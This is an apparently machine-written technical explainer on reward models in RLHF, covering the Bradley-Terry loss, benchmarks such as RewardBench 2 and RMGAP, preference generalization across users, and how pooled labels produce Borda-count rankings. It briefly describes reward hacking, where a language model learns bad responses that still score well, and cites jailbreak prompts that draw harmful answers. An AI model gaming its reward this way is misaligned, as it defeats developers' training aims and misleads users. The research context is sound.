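# Whether Reward Models Generalize Across Different Users' Preferences

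## What does a reward model do, and how is its accuracy usually measured?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which is used in place of a person's judgment of how good the response is. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use these scores late in training to make good responses more likely. They can also use the scores after training to pick the best of several responses from the model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the full process of collecting human judgments, fitting a reward model to them, and training a language model on its scores.

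Some tasks do not need a learned reward. Training in mathematics and programming often relies on programs that check an answer or run code against tests. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diffusion Reward Models* that general requests have no such check. No program can tell a tactful condolence letter from a clumsy one, for example, so developers still depend on learned reward models for these requests, and the reward model's errors carry over into whatever they train with it.

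Users also want different things from the same request. A nurse and a patient may ask the same question about a drug, but the answer that suits one will frustrate the other. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses the term "preference generalization" for the ability to rank responses correctly under such differing preferences. The usual accuracy tests don't measure this ability because of how developers build reward models and how benchmark designers grade them.

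### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually show an annotator two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. This produces a preference pair, with one response marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers rarely ask for scores out of ten, because two people who think a response is equally good may score it differently.

Human comparisons are expensive, and developers increasingly have language models supply the judgments instead, as Wu (2025) describes in the survey *Sailing by the Stars*. Developers often combine the two sources. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of openly available reward models, annotators verified a relatively small set of pairs by hand, using search engines and code execution to check facts and programs. Language models then labelled far more pairs, using similar human-labelled ones as examples. The final training set held 26 million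 pairs.

To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose response A has a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The gap is 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer A in about 73% of comparisons. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the gap, so a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

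Training runs this in reverse. The comparisons are known, the scores are not, and the developer looks for scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimizing the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the annotator in the example chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Choosing B also produces a larger correction, because the gradient with respect to the score gap is 0.73 in magnitude rather than 0.27. Over many pairs, training adjusts the model's parameters so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones, and this pattern may extend to responses that no annotator saw.

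Developers can then use the scores in two main ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to raise the average score. Developers usually also penalize the language model for moving far from its starting version. Without this penalty, training tends to produce bad responses that score well, which is called reward hacking.

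The other use, best-of-N sampling, doesn't change the language model. The model generates N responses, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The result can't be better than the best of those N responses. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system reached 97.8% accuracy when choosing among ten responses to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A perfect selector would have reached 97.9%.

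### Scalar, generative and implicit reward models

A scalar reward model is a language model whose last layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced. The new layer (the "head") turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number. The model scores each response separately, and developers usually train it with the Bradley-Terry loss above. The Skywork models are scalar reward models.

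A generative reward model writes its judgment as text, often after some reasoning, or supplies the probability of a word such as "Yes" when asked whether a response is good. A general-purpose chatbot instructed to act as a judge counts as one. *RRC* (2026) reports that generative models rank responses much better than scalar ones trained on the same preference data, yet bring only marginal gains when their output serves as the score in reinforcement learning. Generative models that compare two responses side by side can also be sensitive to the order of the responses. When Nandakishore (2026) swapped the order in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, a generative judge with 8 billion parameters changed its decision on 22% of items, while a scalar model of about the same size did so on 0.2%.

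An implicit reward model has no scoring layer at all. It comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on preference pairs directly and skips the separate reward model. The trained model still defines a reward, namely how much more probable it makes a response y to a prompt x than a reference model does, usually the model from which training began:

r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

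Here π is the trained model, π_ref the reference model, and β a fixed positive constant. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that scalar and implicit models can rank responses differently even when they share the same data, loss and underlying language model. Implicit models rely more on the specific words of a response, and they usually did worse than scalar models when the researchers paraphrased or translated the test responses. When the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code, implicit models did as well as scalar models or better.

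### Two ways to count a hit

All three types produce a ranking, so the same tests can grade them. The simplest test takes preference pairs that the model did not see in training and counts how often the chosen response gets the higher score. For n pairs, with prompt xᵢ, chosen response cᵢ and rejected response dᵢ, and with I( ) equal to 1 when the statement inside holds and 0 otherwise:

pairwise accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ I( r(xᵢ, cᵢ) > r(xᵢ, dᵢ) )

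Best-of-N accuracy sets the chosen response against several rejected ones at once. For m cases, each with rejected responses dᵢ₁, dᵢ₂ and so on:

best-of-N accuracy = (1/m) · Σᵢ I( r(xᵢ, cᵢ) > r(xᵢ, dᵢⱼ) for every j )

With four candidates, a case counts as wrong if any of the three rejected responses scores higher than the chosen one. Random scores give 50% with two candidates and 25% with four, so percentages from the two measures aren't directly comparable. Nandakishore reports both measures for the same scalar model on the same material. The model, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, got 95.0% when each chosen response was compared with the three rejected ones one at a time, and 87.6% when the chosen response had to outscore all three. If the three comparisons were independent, 95% accuracy on each would give about 86% on all three, so the model's errors cluster slightly in the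 same cases.

The stricter count is still used for new kinds of tasks. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which covers long research reports, counts a model as correct only if it scores the chosen report above every rejected one. A harder version of the test requires the model to rank all the reports in the right order.

Studies also differ in how they score ties. Razin and colleagues give half a point for a tie. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, give none, which matters a good deal for judges that give whole-number scores from 1 to 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off, produced ties on about 20% of their four-candidate cases. Averaging eight scores for each response cut the ties to 4.5% and raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, so some of the apparent poor judgment was due to noise and the coarse scale.

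### The standard benchmarks

*RewardBench* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was the first benchmark for the reward models used in RLHF. It has 2,985 prompts in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Each prompt has one chosen and one rejected response. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), many of the pairs came from existing chatbot tests, and the designers verified their labels by hand. Others pair working code with buggy code, or a proper refusal with an improper one.

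RM-Bench tests for two weaknesses in reward models, missing small errors of content and favouring a polished style. It varies the style of right and wrong answers separately to create easy, normal and hard conditions. In the hard condition, the wrong answer has the more polished style. The effect can be large. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a strong scalar model of its time, scored 92.1% in the easy condition and 54.0% in the hard one. RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios, grouped under helpfulness and harmlessness, and includes best-of-N tests as well as pairwise comparisons. Its labels record which response people or a judging model preferred, whereas those in RM-Bench and RewardBench are based on correctness.

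*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is Ai2's harder successor to RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from real conversations that had not been public before, so models could not have been trained on them. Each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, except in the Ties domain. The table gives the domains and the scores of the best Skywork-Reward-V2 model.

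| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models independently judge it accurate | 87.9 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It meets a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u", that a program can check | 67.8 |
| Math | 183 | It has the correct answer, by majority vote and then a manual check | 83.1 |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as a rubric requires, with human verification | 97.3 |
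| Focus | 495 | It answers the actual prompt, while the wrong responses drift off it | 99.2 |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers, such as any colour of the rainbow | 83.9 |

The official score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, here 86.5%. That result, from July 2025, is still among the highest published. In June 2026 Chen and colleagues reported 85.0% for Skill-RM, a generative judge that uses rubrics and checklists, and 86.0% with added evidence specific to each example. The lowest score in the table is for precise instruction following, the domain where the right response depends most on an explicit demand in the prompt.

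Some figures that look higher are not comparable with official scores. Lail and Markham reached 85.8% with a small prompted judge, and Nandakishore reached 87.6%, but both left out Ties and averaged over prompts instead of domains. Averaging over prompts gives less weight to precise instruction following, the hardest domain, which makes up a sixth of the official score but under a tenth of the prompts.

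Ai2's original *RewardBench* is now mostly of historical interest. Starling-RM-34B led its leaderboard in March 2024, but by July 2025 the best Skywork model scored 97.8%, leaving little room to measure further improvement. When *RewardBench 2* came out, leading models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on the original.

### Why one response is right for everybody

Measuring accuracy requires labels for which response is better, and the benchmark designers tried to make these labels hard to dispute. The pairs in *RewardBench* differ for subtle but verifiable reasons, such as a bug or a false statement. Malik and colleagues decided against labels based on people's preferences because such labels would make one group's subjective taste the standard for accuracy. In the Safety domain, where users might disagree about what a model should do, they kept to conservative cases.

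They had good reason to be cautious. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of only about 63% among annotators on a widely used set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. With labels like those, a low score could mean that the reward model is bad or that the annotators disagreed, and nobody could tell which. Whether code has a bug, however, doesn't depend on a user's preferences.

The answer key is the same for every user. Zhou and Li argue that RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB all assume a universal preference, meaning one ranking of the responses that holds for everyone. They make the same criticism of WritingPreferenceBench, which tests subjective quality in creative writing but also applies a fixed standard. Even Ties, which accepts several right answers to a question, accepts the same ones for every user. The assumption is harmless for comparing working code with broken code, but it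 fails for two correct explanations of a drug's side effects, one in clinical terms and one in plain words, because the better response depends on who is asking. The benchmarks mostly avoid such pairs, so a reward model that always favoured the clinical version could still get a perfect score on them.

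## What does it mean to generalize across preferences, and why is average accuracy not enough?

A reward model that always favours the clinical explanation of a drug matches the nurse's preference but not the patient's. A tester can only discover this by changing who is asking while keeping the question and both explanations the same.

Zhou and Li divide preference generalization into sensitivity and consistency. A sensitive reward model changes its ranking when users want different things, and a consistent one keeps the same ranking when users want the same thing but phrase it differently.

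### The definition in symbols

Let x be a task, such as a question about a drug, and let Y be a fixed set of candidate responses. Users bring different preferences to the task, and Z is the set of those preferences. Each preference z makes one response the right one; call it y*(z). The reward model gives a response y the score r(x, z, y). Best-of-N accuracy across preferences is then:

accuracy = (1/|Z|) · Σ_z I( r(x, z, y*(z)) > r(x, z, y) for every other y in Y )

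Here |Z| is the number of preferences, and a benchmark averages the result over many tasks. The pairwise version counts each comparison with a rejected response separately. The sum varies only the preference z and keeps the task and responses fixed, whereas an ordinary benchmark changes the task and responses from one case to the next.

Zhou and Li put the preference inside the prompt, so their formulas have no z. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the preference separate, as a principle P in the score S(P, Q, X), where Q is the prompt and X is the response.

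A preference-blind model ranks the responses in Y the same way for every z, though its scores may still vary with z. For example, if every response gets three more points when the user is a beginner, the order doesn't change, so the model is still preference-blind.

To measure consistency, Zhou and Li have the model rank four responses under three phrasings of one request. A case counts as consistent only if the full ranking is the same under all three. One reason to want this consistency comes from research showing that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites this effect and argues that a model should not learn variation caused by wording or the order of presentation. Annotators' labels can contain such variation, so a reward model that fits the labels closely may learn it.

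Consistency means little without accuracy, because a model whose ranking never changes scores 100% even if the ranking is wrong. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so a model that ranks at random gives the same order three times in only 1 case in 576, or about 0.2%. The measure also counts changes in the order of the losing responses. A model that always put the right response first and shuffled the other three would have perfect accuracy but a consistency of 1 in 36, under 3%. A user who sees only the top response would never notice the difference, though it could matter in reinforcement learning, which uses every score.

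### Other things researchers call generalization

Most work on reward models uses "generalization" differently. Razin and colleagues measure it as accuracy on preference pairs that were not in the training data. In one of their experiments, each prompt describes a graph, and the correct response is a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. On new graphs, the scalar model picked the correct route 98.0% of the time and the implicit model 99.3%. The task involved no user's preferences, because whether a route is correct doesn't depend on who judges it.

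Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the prompts more drastically in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. They took 1,000 prompts, collected five responses to each, and looked for the response pairs on which two reward models disagreed most. A single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged which reward model was right. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Llama 3.1 came last of the ten reward models, agreeing with the judge in 24.9% of its cases. Yet the same model came second among eight scalar models in Zhou and Li's test of differing preferences. The best scalar model in Zhou and Li's test, a related model built on Qwen3, came seventh of ten in Luo and colleagues' test.

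This comparison is rough because Luo and colleagues chose cases for disagreement, so 24.9% doesn't estimate how often the Skywork model is right in general. Each model's score is also based on 90 cases and one judge's taste. Still, a good result in one sense of generalization evidently doesn't guarantee a good result in the other.

A reward model can also be applied to an entirely new dataset. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained strong reward models on labels from weaker ones, then tested them on other preference datasets in the same broad category, such as helpfulness. Methods that did well on the original dataset often did poorly on the others. For the best method, the weak labels accounted for only 0.23 points of an average shortfall of 5.45 points on the new datasets.

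Le and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets differ in several ways at once, including prompts, response style and annotator preferences. A drop in accuracy could therefore mean that the model performs poorly on unfamiliar prompts, or that the new annotators have different preferences, in which case the model may still be accurate for the original annotators. Keeping x and Y fixed removes this ambiguity.

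In all these tests, each pair has one right answer. *UXBench Pro* (2026) criticizes RMB and RewardBench 2 for much the same reasons that Zhou and Li criticize earlier benchmarks.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines a "reward-model generalization gap" that is different from failing to generalize across users. This gap arises during reinforcement learning. As the language model changes, it writes responses unlike those in the preference data, and the reward model may judge them less well. Reward hacking exploits this gap and can happen even if all users agree.

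*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) deals with raters who took no part in training. This comes much closer to Zhou and Li's sense, because the preference itself is new. The paper proves a bound on the error for new raters, part of which no amount of data from the old raters can remove. The reason is a matter of sampling. With m raters and n comparisons from each, the variance of the estimated loss is:

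variance = B/m + W/(m·n)

Suppose B, the variance between raters, is 0.04 and W, the variance among one rater's comparisons, is 0.20. The variance of the average is 0.0042 with ten raters making 100 comparisons each and 0.00024 with 1,000 raters making one each, about 17 times lower for the same number of labels. For the same reason, test results for five user profiles are weak evidence about a sixth, however many pairs each profile contributes.

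### What a preference-blind model can score

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot for a lentil soup recipe. Seventy cook often and want a short list of ingredients and steps. The other thirty have never made soup and want every step explained. Response A gives the short recipe, response B explains every step, and both make a good soup.

A preference-blind model must rank the same recipe first for everyone. If it chooses A, its accuracy is 100% for the experienced cooks and 0% for the beginners, which averages to 70%. No other blind model does better. Choosing B gives 30%, and choosing A at random 70% of the time gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. In general, if a share p of users prefers A, a blind model's average accuracy can't exceed the larger of p and 1 − p, however much training data it has.

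The highest accuracy a fixed ranking can reach is lower when a test gives every preference equal weight. We can add response C, which explains the chemistry of each step, and response D, which is chatty and full of family stories. Four users each want a different response. Any two responses, say A and C, are now compared twice, once for the user who wants A and once for the user who wants C. A fixed ranking gets one of these comparisons right and the other wrong. The same is true of all six pairs, so the model gets 6 of 12 comparisons right, or exactly 50%. Only one response can be ranked first, so the model's best-of-four accuracy is exactly 25%. Every fixed ranking gives these results, and the model's consistency is 100%.

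Zhou and Li built their benchmark, RMGAP, this way. One model they tested, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 50.01% on pairs and 25.15% on best-of-four. A model with a fixed ranking and a model that scores at random would both get about these results, so the two figures can't distinguish them. Ranking consistency can, because it would be 100% for the fixed ranking and about 0.2% for random scoring.

On RewardBench 2, by contrast, a preference-blind model could score 100%, because the wrong responses are wrong for every user.

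Tests that include a user's preference can differ in how much a model needs that preference to score well. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, ran nine models on Preference Bench, a dataset in which every pair comes with a written criterion. Without the criterion, the models still agreed with 80% to 95% of the labels, because the response that met the criterion was usually the better one overall. On the researchers' own data, in which every preference has a counterpart that reverses it, the same models scored between 49% and 52% without the context.

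An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the score of a model that doesn't know the user's preference. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' standards, even the best model scored below 76% in every domain. A score of 76% would be a large gain if a model that didn't know the preference scored 50%, but almost no gain if it scored 75%.

### What an average hides

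Very different models can have the same average accuracy. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of three models on the soup recipes. In the last column, the model ranks the recipes for each person using the preference of another person picked at random.

| Model | Experienced cooks | Beginners | Average over people | Average over the two groups | Average with another person's preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
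| Always puts the short recipe first | 100 | 0 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Right 70% of the time for both groups | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 53 |
| Always right | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 58 |

The blind model and the model that is right 70% of the time for everyone have the same average accuracy over people. Their averages over groups differ, because the beginners then count as much as the experienced cooks. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports an average over groups, called macro accuracy, for a reward model that adapts to users. Macro accuracy was 65.21%, and accuracy over all samples was 65.32%. Since these are close even though the groups differed greatly in size, the model evidently didn't get its average from the large groups alone. But the groups came from the paper's own clustering method, and an average over groups can still hide a group for which the model does badly.

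The last column tests whether the model uses the preference at all. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) scores a user's pairs once with a reward fitted to that user and once with a reward fitted to a randomly chosen other user. The difference is the gain from personalization. In the soup example, this gain is 0 points for the blind model, 17 for the model that is right 70% of the time and 42 for the perfect one. The perfect model can't gain more because two people picked at random often want the same recipe.

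*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) changes a single user's preference by reversing the labels on some of the user's past choices while leaving all the text unchanged. It includes only reversals that make the other response correct under the dataset's rules. The flip rate is the share of initially correct predictions that then change. A preference-blind model would have a flip rate of zero.

Looking at the disputed cases separately also helps. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) collects pairs on which people in a given country disagree with a global reward model. The global model gets 0% on these pairs by construction, regardless of its average accuracy. The paper warns against relying on this subset alone, because a model that does well on it but badly on the full test may just favor unusual opinions.

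Researchers also have to decide which users count as a minority. *PAFO* (2026) gives each simulated user a support rate, which is the average share of other users who agree with that user's preference pairs, and treats the 15% of users with the lowest rates as the minority. In the soup example, each beginner has a support rate of about 29% (29 of the 99 other users), and each experienced cook has about 70%. But beginners are 30% of the users, so a 15% cut-off would leave half of them out of the minority.

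### Judgments that depend on the circumstances

Pitis and colleagues use a distinction from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen to explain why such splits are common. A value judgment is basic if the person making it means it to hold in every conceivable situation, and non-basic otherwise. Someone who says that a short recipe is better than a long one would usually take it back if they learned that the cook is a beginner, so the judgment is non-basic.

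Many, perhaps most, of the comparisons annotators make are non-basic. For example, Pitis and colleagues note that a doctor may need a different answer to a medical question than a layperson does, and that good advice on etiquette varies from place to place. Annotators rarely know who is asking or where, so they have to make assumptions. If one annotator pictures a doctor and another pictures a worried parent, they can disagree without either being mistaken. This may partly explain the low agreement among annotators.

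Few judgments are basic in the strict sense. Working code is better than buggy code for almost everyone, but a teacher who needs a debugging exercise would choose the buggy version.

### Two sources of error

A reward model can fail the beginner in two ways. It may wrongly infer that the user is an experienced cook, or it may correctly infer that the user is a beginner but mispredict what beginners like. Pitis and colleagues derive a bound that separates these two errors.

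They assume that a user has an intent and that the prompt reveals only part of it. A context z, such as "beginner", narrows the intent down. Let p_z be the probability of context z given the prompt, and let Δ_z be the true gap in value between responses A and B in that context. The overall gap Δ is the average of these gaps, weighted by probability. (Ordinary training combines users differently, by a rule equivalent to a Borda count, a voting method.) The model has its own versions of these quantities, marked here with a hat. The error in the overall gap is:

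Δ − Δ̂ = Σ_z p_z·Δ_z − Σ_z p̂_z·Δ̂_z

Adding and subtracting Σ_z p_z·Δ̂_z leaves the total unchanged and allows a regrouping:

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ_z p_z·(Δ_z − Δ̂_z) + Σ_z (p_z − p̂_z)·Δ̂_z

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, which gives the bound:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ_z p_z·|Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ_z |p_z − p̂_z|·|Δ̂_z|

The sum with Δ_z − Δ̂_z is the prediction error, which comes from misjudging the responses in a known context. The sum with p_z − p̂_z is the inference error, which comes from misjudging the context. Here are some invented values for the soup recipes, where a positive gap favours the short one:

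| | Experienced cook | Beginner | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| True gap | +2 | −3 | +0.5 |
| Model's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Model's gap | +1.5 | −2 | −0.25 |

The model gets the overall preference backwards, with an error of 0.75. The prediction error is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.65, and the inference error is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 2, or 0.70. They add up to a bound of 1.35, well above the actual error, because the model's errors about the two groups largely cancel out. The model would rank the recipes correctly for either group if the group were specified.

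For a single user there is one true context c and one context ĉ that the model assumes, and the bound becomes simpler:

|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

Suppose the user is a beginner, but the model scores the responses as if the user were an experienced cook. The true gap is −3 and the model's gap is +1.5, so the error is 4.5 points, of which 1 point is prediction error and 3.5 points are inference error.

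This is the difference between stated and inferred preferences. If the user writes "I have never cooked before", a model that uses this information has no inference error, and only the 1 point of prediction error remains. If the model has to infer the user's experience from a profile or past choices, it can make both kinds of error.

A low inference error does not prove that a model accounts for its users' preferences. Suppose a preference-blind model has a gap of +0.5 for every user. Its inference error for any single user is zero, because the gap is the same whichever context the model assumes. For the beginner, the full error of 3.5 is therefore prediction error, and stating the preference does not reduce it.

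The balance between the errors also depends on how detailed the contexts are. Without any contexts, there is nothing to infer, so all the error is prediction error. If the context were "the preferred response is B", judging the responses would be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as producing the right answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes. Their experiments give this some support, because models did better with a one-sentence criterion than with a scenario, and most did worse still with a general user profile.

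The bound is a limited guide to accuracy because it concerns the size of the gap, not the ranking. An error of 1 would not change the ranking if the true gap were −3, but could reverse it if the gap were 0.5.

### Is this just instruction following?

When users write their preferences into the prompt, a sceptic could drop z from the notation, treat each combination of a task and a preference as another prompt, and use the ordinary accuracy formula. On this view, preference generalization is just the ability to recognize which response follows the instructions.

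Much of this is right. Zhou and Li use the ordinary formulas, and Yu and colleagues compare their principle-following reward models to instruction-following language models. Existing benchmarks also test this ability. RewardBench 2 includes a domain for precise instruction following, and PPE Correctness, another benchmark that Wang and colleagues use, draws some of its tasks from IFEval, a test of checkable instructions. A reward model that judged every possible prompt correctly would also pass every test of stated preferences.

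A test can include written criteria without measuring whether the model uses them. On Preference Bench, a judge model called Prometheus-2, which its developers had trained on similar data, scored 95.0% without the criteria and 95.1% with them. Its high accuracy therefore does not show that it applies the criteria. If the same responses win under one preference and lose under another, a model can't pass the test just by recognizing responses that are good in general.

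Yu and colleagues argue that a reward model should score the same responses differently for a customer service chatbot, where brevity may matter most, and for a research assistant, where detail may. In their benchmark, however, language models write new responses for each combination of prompt and written principle. The benchmark doesn't reuse the same responses with an opposing principle, so a model's score can't directly show whether its ranking of them would reverse.

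Preferences are also often less explicit than instructions. A program can check whether a response avoids the letter "u", but not whether an explanation of armed robbery suits a safety workshop for teenagers, which is one of the requests in RMGAP. Zhou and Li had language models write such requests without naming the style they wanted, so a reward model has to infer from the prompt that teenagers at a workshop need plain, conversational language.

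The objection also applies only to stated preferences. If a beginner asks for a lentil soup recipe and says nothing else, both recipes follow the instruction. The model may have a record of the recipes this person chose before, but tests of instruction following don't measure whether it can use that record.

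## Why does ordinary training tend to produce one ranking for everyone?

If a beginner and an experienced cook both type "lentil soup recipe", an ordinary reward model receives the same input and gives each candidate response the same score for both users. Its training data usually record which response was preferred but not who chose it, so training pools the preferences of everyone who supplied labels.

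Even when users write what they want in the prompt, a reward model may give it little weight, because length or formatting is often enough to tell the chosen response from the rejected one. A model that relies on these shortcuts also ranks responses the same way for everyone, but this problem needs a different fix from the one caused by pooling.

### How pooled labels turn into a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the person's income or the instructions they were following. They prove that Bradley-Terry training on data with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average win rate against the alternatives:

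Borda(a) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

The reason is fairly simple. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the loss is lowest when each response's predicted win rates add up to its observed ones:

Σ_b sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

The left side is larger for a response with a higher score. The response with the best average win rate must therefore get the highest score, and so on down the list. (The full proof adds a small penalty on large scores, so that a best solution always exists.)

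Suppose 60% of users rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Averaging each response's win rate over its two rivals gives these Borda counts:

- A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- B: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- C: (0.4 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.2

The pooled order is B, A, C. No user holds this order, and it puts B first although 60% of users prefer A to both of the others. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these data puts B about 0.31 points above A, and C about 1.24 points below A. Those scores reproduce the average win rates exactly but get one of the three comparisons backwards:

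| Comparison | Users who prefer the first response (%) | Fitted model's prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 42 |
| A against C | 60 | 78 |
| B against C | 100 | 82 |

The soup recipe example showed that a preference-blind model's accuracy has a limit, and here ordinary training falls short of it. The pooled order gets two of three comparisons right for each group, or 67%. Always ranking A, B, C would get all three right for the majority and one of three right for the minority, which averages 73% across all users.

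B leads only because C is among the responses. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40, because with two responses the Borda count is the same as a majority vote. The majority could also make A win by misreporting its preferences. If its members reported the order A, C, B, the counts would be 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have this incentive in RLHF, since Borda voting is known to reward misreporting.

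The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can assign any scores. Real datasets often have only one pair per prompt, so the Borda count is an idealized description of the ranking they produce. If annotators compared A with B far more often than they compared either with C, the fitted ranking would put A first.

Pooling users' preferences can also be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context only adds the same kind of noise to every response, and the noise's distribution isn't too unusual, the learned order matches the order of average benefit to users. The two orders may not match when the hidden differences favour particular responses.

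One example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of the students who give feedback have high incomes and prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The trained chatbot therefore mentions the grants less often, which helps the majority slightly but seriously harms students who need the money.

Comparisons can't reveal this imbalance. Suppose mentioning the grants makes an answer one point worse for 80% of students and ten points better for the 20% with low incomes. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 points. If low-income students gained only two points, the average would be a loss of 0.4. In both cases, the comparisons split 80–20 against mentioning the grants. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always rank options correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited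 data.

### Keeping the disagreement

Distributional preference learning is their partial remedy. It gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the model predicts:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each score in a fixed list. The more people disagree about a response, the wider its range of scores should be.

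Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's comparison data, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model wasn't told which criterion each label reflected. They measured the share of variation in scores that came from differences between responses rather than from the spread of scores for each response. When they modeled each response's scores as a normal distribution, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined. The lower share on the combined data showed that the method could detect the mix of standards.

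The spread can also guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. The categorical model did worse, at 32.1%, but ranking responses by the first percentile of each one's range of scores cut its rate to 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was then 66.2%, against the standard model's 68.2%. Ranking by a pessimistic score makes sense when one objection should block a response for everybody. If users were choosing soup recipes, it would select the recipe that the fewest people hate and give it to every user, whatever their tastes.

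A spread of scores doesn't show which user wants which response. In one population, half of the users might give the short recipe 2 points and the detailed one 0, while the other half do the opposite. In another, half might give both recipes 2 points and the other half give both 0, with everyone choosing between the two by coin toss. Each recipe has the same distribution of scores in both populations, and comparisons split 50–50 in both, but only the first population has users who need different recipes. The method treats the two scores as independent draws, so it doesn't record whether people who like one recipe dislike the other. Even if it did, it would need information about a user to tell which half they belong to.

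In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) preserve the disagreement differently, by training several reward functions, each with its own ranking and weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that favour one response equals the share of annotators who favour it. For the users above, a function that ranks A, B, C with weight 0.6 and one that ranks B, C, A with weight 0.4 would be perfectly calibrated. The researchers measure miscalibration as the average squared difference between the total weight and the annotator share.

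A small set of reward functions can closely approximate how annotators' preferences are split, for the same reason that a small poll can. Suppose a share p of annotators prefers one response. If we draw k annotators at random and use their rankings as reward functions, the expected squared error for that pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of 25 functions must therefore have an average squared error of 0.01 or less, or an error of about ten percentage points. Finding a good set is harder. Halpern and colleagues prove that if P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science, no fast algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set. In practice, they train the functions one after another, each on the error left by the earlier ones.

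The test used four datasets with several judgments per pair. On new prompts, two to four functions matched the vote shares better than any single model that always picks one winner could, and the gains levelled off at about six. Such a model is easy to beat because it treats a 60–40 split as 100–0, but the comparison is relevant because best-of-N sampling with a single reward model also picks one winner every time.

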